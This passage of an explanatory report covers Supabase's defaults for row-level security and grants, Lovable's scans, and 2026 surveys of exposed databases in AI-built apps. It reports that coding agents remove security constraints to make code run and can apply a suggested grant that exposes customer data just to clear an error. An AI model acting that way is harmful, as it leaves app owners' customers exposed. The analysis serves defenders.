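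In Lovable's own testing, security memory reduced ignored findings by about 20%. It also made scans more accurate, though Lovable doesn't say by how much, how many projects it tested or how it chose them. Owners would ignore fewer findings if the scanner stopped raising false alarms, but also if it stopped reporting real faults that they tended to dismiss. To tell these apart, Lovable would have to plant known faults in a set of apps and count how many the scanner found with and without security memory.

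The December 2026 overview of the checks doesn't mention security memory. Since the autumn, Lovable has also had a general project memory, which stores preferences, decisions and facts that users state while they build. On paid plans, Lovable compares this memory with the app's code and chat in the background, and removes or rewrites what no longer applies. It leaves rules that the user asked for as written. It is unclear whether project memory has replaced security memory, or whether the checks read it at all.

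## Defaults in Supabase: row-level security, grants and the 2026 change

Lovable's scans look for open tables after a model has created them, whereas a default determines whether a table is open at creation if nobody chooses a setting. Supabase did enable row-level security by default, but only for tables created in one particular way.

### Two ways to create the same table

Supabase turns on row-level security when someone builds the bookings table with the dashboard form. If Lovable's model creates the same table with SQL, row-level security is off unless the model adds the line that enables it. Under the old default grants, a stranger could read all three rows of the table created with SQL, but none from the one built in the dashboard.

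In a review of its security work, Supabase (2026) lists the dashboard default among the changes of 2025, and Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas, direcciones* (2026) dates it after the March discovery. The exact date makes no difference to the apps that Palmer and Low scanned, because Lovable created their tables with SQL and, as of October 2026, the default still applied only to tables made in the dashboard.

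The split made some sense when people wrote their own SQL, because a beginner would probably use the form and someone typing `create table` could be expected to know what else the table needed. Language models now write SQL for people who can't read it. Lovable tells users that they can create tables and access policies "directly through natural language requests", so its least experienced customers create tables with SQL, the method that Supabase had left to experts.

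### What Supabase added in 2025

Most of the measures in Supabase's review tell an owner about an open table. One of them prevents it.

| Measure | What it does | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Marks tables without row-level security in the dashboard | Open the dashboard and understand the label |
| Email alert | Notifies the project's owner when a table has row-level security off | Read the email and fix the table |
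| Security Advisor | Checks for missing row-level security, loose policies and exposed sensitive columns, and sends a weekly summary | Decide which findings matter |
| Dashboard assistant | Writes and applies policies from a plain-language description | Describe who may see what, and judge the result |
| Event trigger | Switches on row-level security for each new table | Turn the trigger on once, then add policies |

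The Security Advisor runs Splinter, an open-source program that checks a database's settings against a list of known mistakes. Lovable's first scan was also based on it. Coding agents can run Splinter through a connection that Supabase provides, so they can check their own work without waiting for the weekly email.

An event trigger is a piece of code that Postgres runs whenever someone changes the structure of the database. A simplified one for this purpose looks like this:

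```sql
create function protect_new_tables() returns event_trigger
language plpgsql as $$
declare
  t record;
begin
  for t in
    select * from pg_event_trigger_ddl_commands()
    where object_type = 'table' and schema_name = 'public'
  loop
    execute format(
      'alter table %s enable row level security', t.object_identity);
  end loop;
end;
$$;

create event trigger protect_new_tables
on ddl_command_end
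when tag in ('CREATE TABLE')
execute function protect_new_tables();
```

Postgres runs the function at the end of every `create table` command, and the function enables row-level security on the new table. If Lovable's model omits this step for the bookings table, the trigger still does it, and the table returns no rows until someone writes a policy.

Unlike the dashboard default, the trigger works for every method of creating a table. Someone has to turn it on, which Supabase reduced to one click in the dashboard, but the owner of the booking site would need to know that the setting existed and why it mattered. The trigger also does not affect older tables, and it does not prevent a model from later disabling row-level security or adding a policy with `using (true)`.

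In April 2026 Supabase added the RLS Tester, which lets owners see what a stranger can see. According to the changelog, this preview feature runs a read query under any role and shows which policies apply. Ordinary dashboard queries can't show this because they skip row-level security. With the tester, the maintainer of Linkable could have repeated Palmer's signed-out request. But it tests only reads, so it would not have revealed that strangers could add a false payment record.

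### The end of automatic grants

On 28 April 2026, Supabase announced that new tables in the public schema would no longer receive grants automatically. The Data API can't reach such a table until someone writes a grant for it.

Postgres keeps a list of the permissions to attach to each new table. Supabase had filled in that list with its broad automatic grants. The new default takes the permissions to read, add, change and delete rows off the list for all three roles: anon, authenticated and service_role.

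Postgres denies access when the required permission is missing, whether the table was created through the dashboard, the SQL editor, a coding agent or the Management API. Companies such as Lovable use the Management API to control Supabase projects from their own software.

Supabase explained that when it launched, a person reviewed each database change and enabled row-level security on new tables. Automatic grants saved that person a step. By 2026, agents, scripts and AI platforms were also creating tables, often without anyone reviewing the changes. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases.

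This is a good reason for the change, but it already applied in early 2025, when Lovable's users were approving SQL they couldn't read. Replit sent its formal letter about the problem to both Supabase and Lovable on 14 April 2025, just over a year before the announcement. Supabase doesn't mention Lovable or the CVE record in explaining its decision.

The change followed two others that reduced what a stranger could reach by default. In January 2026 Supabase announced that new projects would no longer include GraphQL, a second query interface to the same tables, by default. In March and April it stopped letting holders of the anon key list every table and column in the database. This makes open tables harder to find but doesn't close them, and a stranger can easily guess that a booking site has a table called `bookings`.

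### The dates, and the uncertain October step

| Date in 2026 | Planned change |
|---|---|
| 28 April | Anyone creating a project can choose to have no automatic grants |
| 30 May | New projects have no automatic grants by default |
| 30 October | The same rule applies to new tables in existing projects |

The May step took place, though perhaps not for everyone at once. Supabase first announced in *Breaking Change* (2026) that the setting would become the default for all new projects on 30 May, but later revised this to a gradual rollout over a few weeks. Two projects created in early June could therefore have started with different grants. On 10 June, Supabase's developers changed the default in its command-line tool to match "the new cloud default", according to the record of that code change on Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks software tests.

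It is unclear whether the October step happened on schedule. Ten days before, Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) reported that it was still planned, and in October Supabase still listed the date in its changelog. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, has entries from 30 October to 13 November on subjects as minor as the local time in Vancouver, but none reports that the grants change had taken effect or been postponed. Supabase would probably have needed to announce a delay, because developers had spent six months preparing, so the lack of an announcement is slight evidence that the step went ahead.

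An owner can check whether a project has the new default by running a query from Supabase's security guide that lists the permissions new tables will receive. If select, insert, update and delete are missing from the rows for tables, the new default is in force.

### The bookings table under both defaults

Suppose Lovable's model creates the bookings table and then adds the protections one at a time. The cells below show what a direct request to the Data API would get at each stage.

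| After this step | Old default: stranger | Old default: Ana | New default: stranger | New default: Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the table and add the three bookings | Reads and changes all rows | Reads and changes all rows | Permission error | Permission error |
| Enable row-level security | No rows | No rows | Permission error | Permission error |
| Let customers read their own bookings | No rows | Row 1 | Permission error | Permission error |
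| Grant `select` to authenticated | No rows | Row 1 | Permission error | Row 1 |

Under the old default, a new table is open until the model enables row-level security. If the model stops before granting access under the new default, nobody can use the table, and Ana complains about the error. She would never have noticed that strangers could read her phone number.

The finished tables also differ. The stranger gets an empty result under the old grants and a permission error under the new ones. If someone then adds the loose policy for showing taken appointments to visitors, it immediately exposes all three customers under the old grants, while under the new ones the stranger still gets an error unless someone also grants access to anon.

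The new default makes the `paid` column easier to protect as well. To let Ana correct her phone number, the model can write:

```sql
grant update (phone) on bookings to authenticated;
```

If an update policy limits her to her own row, she can then change `phone` but not `paid`. Under the old default, the model would first have had to revoke her general update permission.

The change most clearly helps tables that no browser needs. Suppose a site keeps the key to its text-message service in a `settings` table that only an edge function reads. Palmer found such keys in exposed tables. Under the old default, forgetting row-level security made the key public. Under the new default, the function gets a permission error at first, because service_role skips row-level security but still needs a grant. Once the model grants service_role access to the table, the function works and strangers still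 can't read the key.

### What stays the same

Existing tables keep their grants, because Postgres copies the default permissions onto a table when it creates it, and later changes to the defaults don't affect that copy. Supabase says in its announcement that existing tables are unaffected, although the timeline entry for 30 October is confusing because it says "tables without explicit grants" will stop being reachable. The change therefore does not close the tables that Palmer and Low found open in March 2025, which remain open unless somebody has since closed them.

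Supabase could have removed the grants from old tables too, but almost every app that reads its data from the browser would have stopped working. Even removing them only where row-level security was off would have broken "My bookings" on any exposed booking site, along with every shop that had deliberately left its product list open. Supabase kept the grants on old tables, so these apps continued to work, and left it to the tables' owners to act on its warnings.

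The 2026 change does not alter how row-level security works, so an overly permissive policy still exposes data. If customers have permission to read the bookings table and its policy for them is `using (true)`, one customer can see another's phone number, even in a new project.

Database functions are a less obvious gap, because Supabase's setting doesn't remove the general default that lets every role call new functions. Among the addresses Palmer published, the new default would at first keep the three tables closed. Anyone could still call the function that returned a Gemini key, although the call would fail if the function relied on the caller's access to a table that had no grant. The change doesn't restrict who can call the two edge functions either.

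New tables in projects that use Supabase's switch also keep some lesser permissions, including one to empty a table completely. The Data API never uses that permission, but a badly written database function could. Supabase publishes a longer set of commands that removes the remaining table permissions and also closes access to functions.

### The error that suggests its own fix

When Ana opens "My bookings" before anyone has written a grant, the Data API returns an error like this:

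```
Error 42501: permission denied for table bookings
Hint: Grant the required privileges to the current role with:
GRANT SELECT ON public.bookings TO authenticated;
```

Supabase included the hint so that an agent could correct itself. The page needs the suggested command to work, but if the model has also left out row-level security, running the command lets every signed-in customer read all three bookings. No further error appears, so an agent that is only clearing errors has no reason to continue.

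The hint depends on who made the failed request. If the agent tests the page without signing in, the hint is to add a grant to anon, which lets strangers read the table.

| What the agent adds to a table with row-level security off | Signed-out stranger | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Permission error | Permission error |
| The hint's grant to authenticated | Permission error | Reads all 3 rows |
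| The hint's grant to anon | Reads all 3 rows | Permission error |
| Both grants | Reads all 3 rows | Reads all 3 rows |

The hint includes only the permission that the failed request needed, so even the last row is better than the old default, which also let both of them add, change and delete bookings. That advantage can shrink as the agent builds the rest of the site, because each new feature that adds, changes or cancels a booking will produce another error and another suggested grant.

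Andriushchenko, Lovable's security chief, said at an event with his counterpart from Supabase that "AI will remove constraints to make code run unless you tell it not to," according to Sharma in *Security Masterclass*. Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities caused by repairs of this kind. A missing grant is slightly different, because adding one is a legitimate part of building the page. It is unclear how often agents add the grant and stop there.

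Supabase's answer is a recipe with three steps, which it tells developers to treat as a unit: grant access, enable row-level security, and add policies. Adapted to bookings, its example is:

```sql
grant select on public.bookings to anon;
grant select, insert, update, delete on public.bookings to authenticated;
grant select, insert, update, delete on public.bookings to service_role;

alter table public.bookings enable row level security;

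create policy "users can read their own rows"
on public.bookings for select
to authenticated
using ( auth.uid() = user_id );
```

This is safe as written, because Ana gets her own row and the stranger gets none. But the first line gives signed-out visitors a permission that the policy never lets them use, and the second lets customers attempt changes that no policy allows. An agent that copies the recipe for every table will restore most of the old grants. Each table then depends entirely on row-level security again, and one loose policy is enough to expose it. The "My bookings" page needs only the `select` grant for `authenticated`.

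The event trigger from 2025 closes this gap better than the recipe does because it doesn't rely on the agent to carry out the second step. The two defaults work best together.

| | New table has row-level security off | Trigger switches row-level security on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grants | Already open | A loose policy opens it |
| No automatic grants | A grant opens it | A grant and a loose policy together open it |

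For a table like bookings, switching on row-level security automatically is a stronger protection than withholding grants by default, because every table the browser uses must have a grant, whereas a loose policy is a mistake. Supabase made withholding grants the default and left the trigger that switches on row-level security optional.

### When Lovable creates the database

The owner of a booking site made today may never see any of these settings. Lovable now enables its built-in backend by default, though owners can connect their own Supabase project instead. The built-in backend uses Supabase's open-source software but needs no separate setup. Lovable uses the conversation to determine what the app needs, then creates the project, tables, policies and edge functions. According to a Supabase customer story, it does nearly all of this through the Management API.

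When the owner makes no security choices, the outcome now depends on Postgres, Supabase and Lovable. Postgres leaves row-level security off, and Supabase sets the initial grants. Lovable then writes SQL that can override both defaults. If its model adds the same broad grants to every table, Supabase's new default makes little practical difference to Lovable's customers. Lovable could also put the event trigger in every project it creates, so that customers wouldn't need to know about it.

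Supabase told platforms that create projects for their own customers, as Lovable does, to put the grants, row-level security and policies in the same migration, a saved set of commands that changes a database's structure. It is unclear which grants Lovable now adds, or whether it uses a trigger. Sharma writes that Lovable "enables RLS by default" but that users still need to write and test the policies. Most of Lovable's users ask the model to write them and trust that it has done so.

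Lovable describes the built-in backend as "secure by default", and Supabase uses the same phrase about Lovable's apps. Turning on row-level security with no policies would justify the phrase, but the app would show no data. Once the model has written policies, the app's safety depends on whether they are correct, which a default can't guarantee.

The change of backend also affects who receives Supabase's warnings. In early 2025, the owner normally had a Supabase account and would have received the warning labels and emails that Supabase introduced that year. With the built-in backend, Lovable presumably holds the account. The owner sees Lovable's own view of the database, which is mainly for viewing and editing records, and relies on Lovable's scans to learn of any problem.

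Lovable's users now create a million projects a week, up from about 175,000 a week in early 2025, and many of these projects have a Supabase backend. At that rate, a fault in how Lovable creates tables by default could reach hundreds of thousands of apps before anyone noticed, but Lovable could fix it for all later apps with one update.

### Defaults, warnings and blocks compared

Supabase and Lovable have tried three ways to keep beginners' tables private: safer defaults, warnings, and Lovable's optional block on publishing apps with critical security findings. These approaches differ most in what happens if the owner does nothing.

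| Measure | If the owner does nothing | What the owner has to understand | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic grants | A new table stays closed | That the page can work and still be unsafe after a grant | Any feature that uses a new table, until someone adds a grant |
| Automatic row-level security | A new table returns no rows | Who should see which rows | Any page that reads a new table, without an error message |
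| Warning | An open table stays open | What the warning means and which fix is right | Nothing |
| Publishing block | The new version stays offline | How to clear the finding without loosening another rule | The launch of a safe app, if the finding is a false alarm |

Warning owners breaks the fewest apps but requires the most work from them. Supabase planned to send four emails about the grants change to the owners and administrators of every active project. Its instructions were full of SQL commands for granting access and writing policies, which a developer could paste into the right file. The owner of a booking site would first have to work out whether the email was about their site, and would probably ask an AI model what to do.

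A publishing block gets the owner's attention because they want the site online. It requires less knowledge from the owner than a warning does if the model can fix the fault, but the owner can't judge the fix any better than before. It also comes too late for a table already open in a live database, since keeping the new version of the site offline doesn't close the Data API.

Safe defaults are the best protection for someone who has never heard of row-level security, because they require no action from an owner until something stops working. However, they inconvenience everyone who creates a table. Firerun expected the October change to cause the most trouble for setup scripts and templates written years ago, which had never needed a grant. It considered these failures preferable to silent exposure because developers would notice them.

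That is true for developers who know why a grant is missing. Someone else may want the old behavior back, and Supabase provides the commands for that. They restore the automatic grants for future tables, and then repair the tables created in the meantime with one line:

```sql
grant select, insert, update, delete on all tables
in schema public to anon, authenticated, service_role;
```

The command applies to every table in the schema, including those the owner had deliberately closed by removing their grants. If row-level security is off on one of those tables, the command opens it to strangers. Supabase tells owners to revoke access to each private table afterwards, so they have to know which tables are meant to be private.

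## Later scans of Lovable and Supabase apps, 2025 to 2026

Supabase left the old grants in place on existing tables, so in 2026 anyone with a list of web addresses could still look for open tables. Two security firms did so, and each examined far more sites than Palmer and Low had and found thousands with readable tables. UpGuard published its results on 25 September, and Crissy Field, a firm in Hamburg, published its own in early November with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt.

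### UpGuard's search of 300,000 domains

UpGuard looked for sites that used Supabase, whatever tool had built them. It collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. Some came from BuiltWith, which records what software websites run on. Others came from the JavaScript of sites in Google's Chrome UX Report, a dataset about sites that Chrome users visit.

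Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, describes the test. UpGuard took the Supabase address and public key from a site's JavaScript and used them to request a table called `users`. If there was no such table, the Data API sometimes suggested another one, with an error roughly like this:

```
GET /rest/v1/users?select=*

Error: Could not find the table 'public.users'
Hint: Perhaps you meant the table 'public.user_profiles'
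```

UpGuard found readable tables in 16,326 databases, but it must have missed others. The booking site has a table called `bookings` and none called `users`, so UpGuard would have caught it only if the error message happened to include the name `bookings`. Supabase keeps its own sign-in records in a separate schema, so an app can have thousands of users without a public table called `users`.

For most of the 16,326, UpGuard looked at table structures and column names instead of downloading the contents. More than half appeared to hold personal data. A smaller share had columns for passwords or sign-in tokens, and a few had columns that appeared to be for bank card details. A column called `email` is good evidence of what a table is for, but the table might contain only a developer's test entries.

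UpGuard therefore examined several databases more closely, to confirm that real people's data was in them.

| Whose database | What a stranger could read |
|---|---|
| An Indian site for adult content | Records of 65,467 users, including passport and driving license details, and more than 100,000 private messages |
| A valet parking service in the northeastern US | More than 100,000 customers' contact details, license plates, visits and tips, with staff notes about them |
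| An African country's consulate in France | Records of 25,000 people, including the emergency housing where each was staying |
| A service for people moving to Canada | Nearly 5,000 client records, and 884 passwords stored as plain text |
| A service in the Philippines that received one-time codes | More than 100,000 text messages |

Infobae describes the Philippine service as a farm of virtual SIM cards for intercepting verification codes, which fraudsters then used to set up accounts. The service's messages included ordinary conversations between ride-hailing drivers and passengers, who had nothing to do with the fraud. UpGuard notified the owners of the apps where it confirmed a serious exposure.

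Dividing the 16,326 databases by the 300,000 domains gives 5.4%, but one database can serve several domains, and some domains may have shown signs of Supabase without yielding a working address and key. If only half the domains led to a database that UpGuard could test, each a different one, the rate among those databases would be about 11%.

Some of the databases had row-level security switched off. In others, developers had switched it on but written bad policies, or had treated the public key as if it were a secret. Switching on row-level security automatically would prevent only the first of these causes, and Clubic gives no numbers for how common each one was.

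The number of sites built by AI agents is also unclear. According to Clubic, UpGuard's researchers said that AI coding agents had created all the sites without people being aware of the configuration. But the researchers also stressed that their study doesn't show that AI was involved in all 16,000 or so cases, according to Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026). Even if agents had built a large share of the sites, that wouldn't show that they make more mistakes than people. Agents create about 60% of Supabase's new databases, so they would account for about 60% of the new open ones if they made mistakes as often as human developers.

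### Crissy Field's search for Lovable apps

Crissy Field looked only at apps made with Lovable. It found them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using pages from December 2025 to September 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) gives the figures for each stage:

1. The firm identified 159,041 Lovable projects, of which 34,545 stored their data in Supabase.
2. Of those 34,545, 24,664 sent database records to the browser when someone first opened the page, without a login.
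3. The firm then made further read-only requests with the same key that the page gives every visitor. On 7,403 sites it could read email addresses, in a total of 10,560 tables.

An app that sends records when it loads isn't necessarily faulty, because the records may be public, such as a shop's products. Readable email addresses are a better sign of trouble, but Crissy Field warned that the 7,403 sites are not a confirmed count of leaks, since some of the addresses were public contact details or test data. It also warned that the projects in Common Crawl don't represent all Lovable apps. Cybernews puts Lovable's own total at more than 50 million projects, so the sample covers about 0.3% of them. Common Crawl also finds pages by following links, so it tends to miss apps that nobody has linked to.

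The count is also incomplete. Crissy Field didn't download whole tables, so its figures cover only the records it retrieved. It seems to have made further requests only to sites that sent records when they loaded, not to the other 9,881 Supabase apps. Like the March 2025 scan, it would therefore have missed open tables that an app's homepage doesn't use.

The individual examples are less open to doubt than the totals. Cybernews describes a lifestyle forum that exposed 80,000 user profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages, and a service provider that exposed over 1,000 passport records, including nationalities and expiry dates. Event organizers and restaurants exposed tens of thousands of orders and tickets, some with ticket codes that someone else might have been able to use to get in. At a property management company, strangers could read AI-written summaries of internal emails about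 tenants and owners. KIberblick also describes a provider that exposed 280,000 emails it had sent to its customers.

Crissy Field also tried to estimate how many sites exposed sensitive data. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Crissy Field used a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and set it to flag a site only at a confidence of 85% or more. The classifier flagged roughly 4,000 sites. The share of those sites that really had sensitive data may differ from 85%, and measuring it would require checking a sample by hand.

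The firm described the faults only as recurring mistakes in access control, withholding details to avoid giving instructions for reproducing them. Cybernews attributes them to missing or unconfigured row-level security. That is probably true of many of the apps, but overly permissive policies could also make the tables readable.

Handelsblatt received the first tips in August and reported that data thieves could have been exploiting the weakness for at least a year, but none of the published examples involves a known theft.

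### Thirty percent, or five

Crissy Field's 7,403 sites can look like a large or small problem, depending on the denominator. The last column uses 3,922 flagged sites, or 15.9% of 24,664.

| Compared with | Number of sites | Readable email addresses (7,403 sites) | Flagged as sensitive (about 3,922 sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that sent records on loading | 24,664 | 30.0% | 15.9% |
| All the Lovable projects on Supabase | 34,545 | 21.4% | 11.4% |
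| All the Lovable projects found | 159,041 | 4.7% | 2.5% |

Ganglani gives the 15.9% as a share of all Lovable apps that use Supabase. That can't be right, since 15.9% of 34,545 is about 5,500 sites, and Ganglani reports 4,000.

For an owner who has connected a Lovable app to Supabase, the 21.4% figure is the most useful of the three email figures because it covers every such app in the sample. The 30% figure leaves out apps whose homepages sent no records. The 4.7% figure counts more than 124,000 other projects as safe, although Crissy Field did not test them. Many were probably simple websites with nothing to leak, but others may have used Lovable's built-in database, which the firm deliberately left out.

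### Smaller scans

Three smaller scans found exposure rates from under 4% to nearly half. KIberblick reports that in May 2026 Christopher Helm examined 670 German websites and found almost half of their Supabase databases open. That rate covers only the sites that used Supabase, so it is based on fewer than 670 databases. The result seems at odds with UpGuard's observation that European developers have better habits, which its researchers credited to data protection laws. Both can be true if Helm's test was more thorough, or if databases in the rest of the world are exposed even more often.

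Modern Pentest, a company that sells penetration tests, examined 107 start-ups from the American program Y Combinator. Clubic, which describes the start-ups as built with Lovable, reports that 28% of them, or about 30, exposed personal data. If the 107 were a random sample of a larger group, the larger group's rate could plausibly be from 20% to 37%.

The third scan deserves a closer look because its numbers don't fit together well. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* has the headline result that 98% of the apps had at least one security flaw. The company sells security tools, and a count of any flaw at all, however minor, will produce an alarming figure for almost any group of websites. The results that bear on open tables are much lower:

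| Result | Apps | Share of 1,072 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flaw of any kind | 1,046 | 98% |
| Strangers can delete records | 172 | 16% |
| Strangers can change records | 172 | 16% |
| Strangers can read whole tables | 39 | 3.6% |

It would be strange for so many more apps to allow deletion than reading, because a delete request needs a filter, and the filter makes the read policies apply too. A stranger who can delete a booking can therefore normally read it. Yet at least 133 of the 172 apps supposedly allowed deletion without having a fully readable table.

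Part of the gap may come from tables that strangers could read only in part. The scanner may also have counted blocked requests as successful attacks. A delete request that matches no rows produces no error, so a scanner that checks only the success code would count a well-protected table as open. The identical totals for deleting and changing records would fit this explanation, since both requests behave the same way. To settle the question, a tester would have to create a record in each app, try to delete it as a stranger, and check whether it was gone, which is hard to do responsibly on other people's sites.

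### Why these rates don't form a trend

Whether exposure rose or fell from Palmer and Low's figure of 10.3% depends on which of Crissy Field's results is the right comparison. Exposure nearly tripled if it is 30%, doubled if it is 21%, and fell by more than half if it is 4.7%.

| Scan | Where the sites came from | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | Lovable's showcase, with or without a database | An altered homepage request returned data | 10.3% |
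| Helm, May 2026 | German websites using Supabase | An open database | Nearly 50% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | Domains with signs of Supabase | A readable table, usually `users` | 5.4% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | Lovable projects in Common Crawl | Readable email addresses | 4.7%, 21.4% or 30.0% |

The 4.7% has the most similar base to the March figure, because both include apps without a Supabase database. But Palmer and Low counted any data that their altered requests returned, so a table of Google Maps tokens would have qualified, while Crissy Field's 7,403 sites all had readable email addresses.

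If Crissy Field had counted every site that sent any records on loading, its rate would have been 15.5% of all projects found. That is too high, since it includes every shop with a public product list. A count by Palmer and Low's method would probably have fallen between 4.7% and 15.5%, and their own 10.3% is near the middle of that range. The two scans therefore don't show whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same, even before allowing for the difference between a showcase and a web archive.

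KIberblick concludes from the Crissy Field study that little had changed overall since Helm's scan in May. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because Helm looked at German sites of any origin while Crissy Field looked at Lovable apps, and part of its sample predates May.

The total number of exposed apps has very likely grown, even if the share of apps with open tables has fallen. Lovable had about 1.2 million apps in early 2025 and more than 50 million projects by November 2026. To keep the total steady, that share would have had to fall to about one fortieth of its earlier level, and nothing in the later scans suggests a drop that large.

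### Errors in the coverage, and two separate faults

In its study, Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects, but most had no Supabase connection that it could test, so the figure is not a count of exposed apps. Of these projects, 24,664 returned some records, which many of them were supposed to do. Ganglani writes incorrectly that they returned complete copies of their tables on loading. Ganglani also refers to passport scans, whereas KIberblick and Cybernews describe records containing passport details.

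UpGuard found signs of exposed personal information in somewhat more than half of the more than 16,000 databases in its study, but Infobae's article opens by saying that all of them expose it. Infobae and Clubic both misname Matt Palmer as "Matt Turner".

Journalists often mention two other incidents from 2026 alongside these exposures, although better row-level security would have prevented neither. According to Axios, Red Access's May report covered about 380,000 publicly reachable apps and other items, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Anyone who found one of these could open it without sending their own request to a database.

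The April incident concerned Lovable's own platform. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* reports that a researcher showed that someone with a free account could read the source code, chat history and login credentials in other people's projects. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* reports that the affected projects were marked public, and that Lovable had closed off their chats in December but reopened them by mistake in February.

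### What the results say about the scans and new defaults

Open tables were still easy to find in September 2026, nearly a year and a half after Lovable released its first security scan. The scans and defaults may have helped, but nobody knows how many tables would have been open without them.

The studies are a particularly poor test of Supabase's change to the grants. Supabase began applying the new default to new projects only on 30 May 2026, after six of the ten months that Crissy Field searched. In projects that already existed, new tables still received the old grants when UpGuard published its report, because Supabase had planned that change for the end of October. An open table in either study may therefore be one that the new default never covered.

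The age of the projects is a weaker excuse for Lovable's scans. Lovable has grown so quickly that only a small fraction of its projects date from before the first scan in April 2025. Common Crawl may favor older projects somewhat, because they have had longer to collect links, but it would have to favor them very strongly for most of the 159,041 to predate the scan. Many of the 7,403 sites with readable email addresses were therefore probably published when Lovable already offered some kind of check.

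The reason those checks didn't close the tables is harder to determine. The scan might have accepted a bad policy, the owner might have ignored a warning, or a later change might have opened a table that was safe at publication. Each would need a different fix. Lovable could find out which happened by comparing the sites with its own scan records.

A new Lovable customer can't learn much about their own risk from either study, because new apps use the built-in database by default and Ganglani notes that Crissy Field didn't examine it. Lovable has more control over that database, which could make these apps safer than the ones in the sample or give many of them a shared fault.

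Measuring the effect of the new default would require a narrower comparison. Supabase could take projects created shortly before and shortly after the default took effect for new projects, and compare how many had tables that signed-out visitors could read when the projects were the same age. Supabase can see the grants and policies directly, so it wouldn't need to send requests to anyone's website. It would still need a way to distinguish tables meant to be public, such as product lists, from private ones, such as customer lists, perhaps by asking a random sample of owners which tables they had meant to make public.
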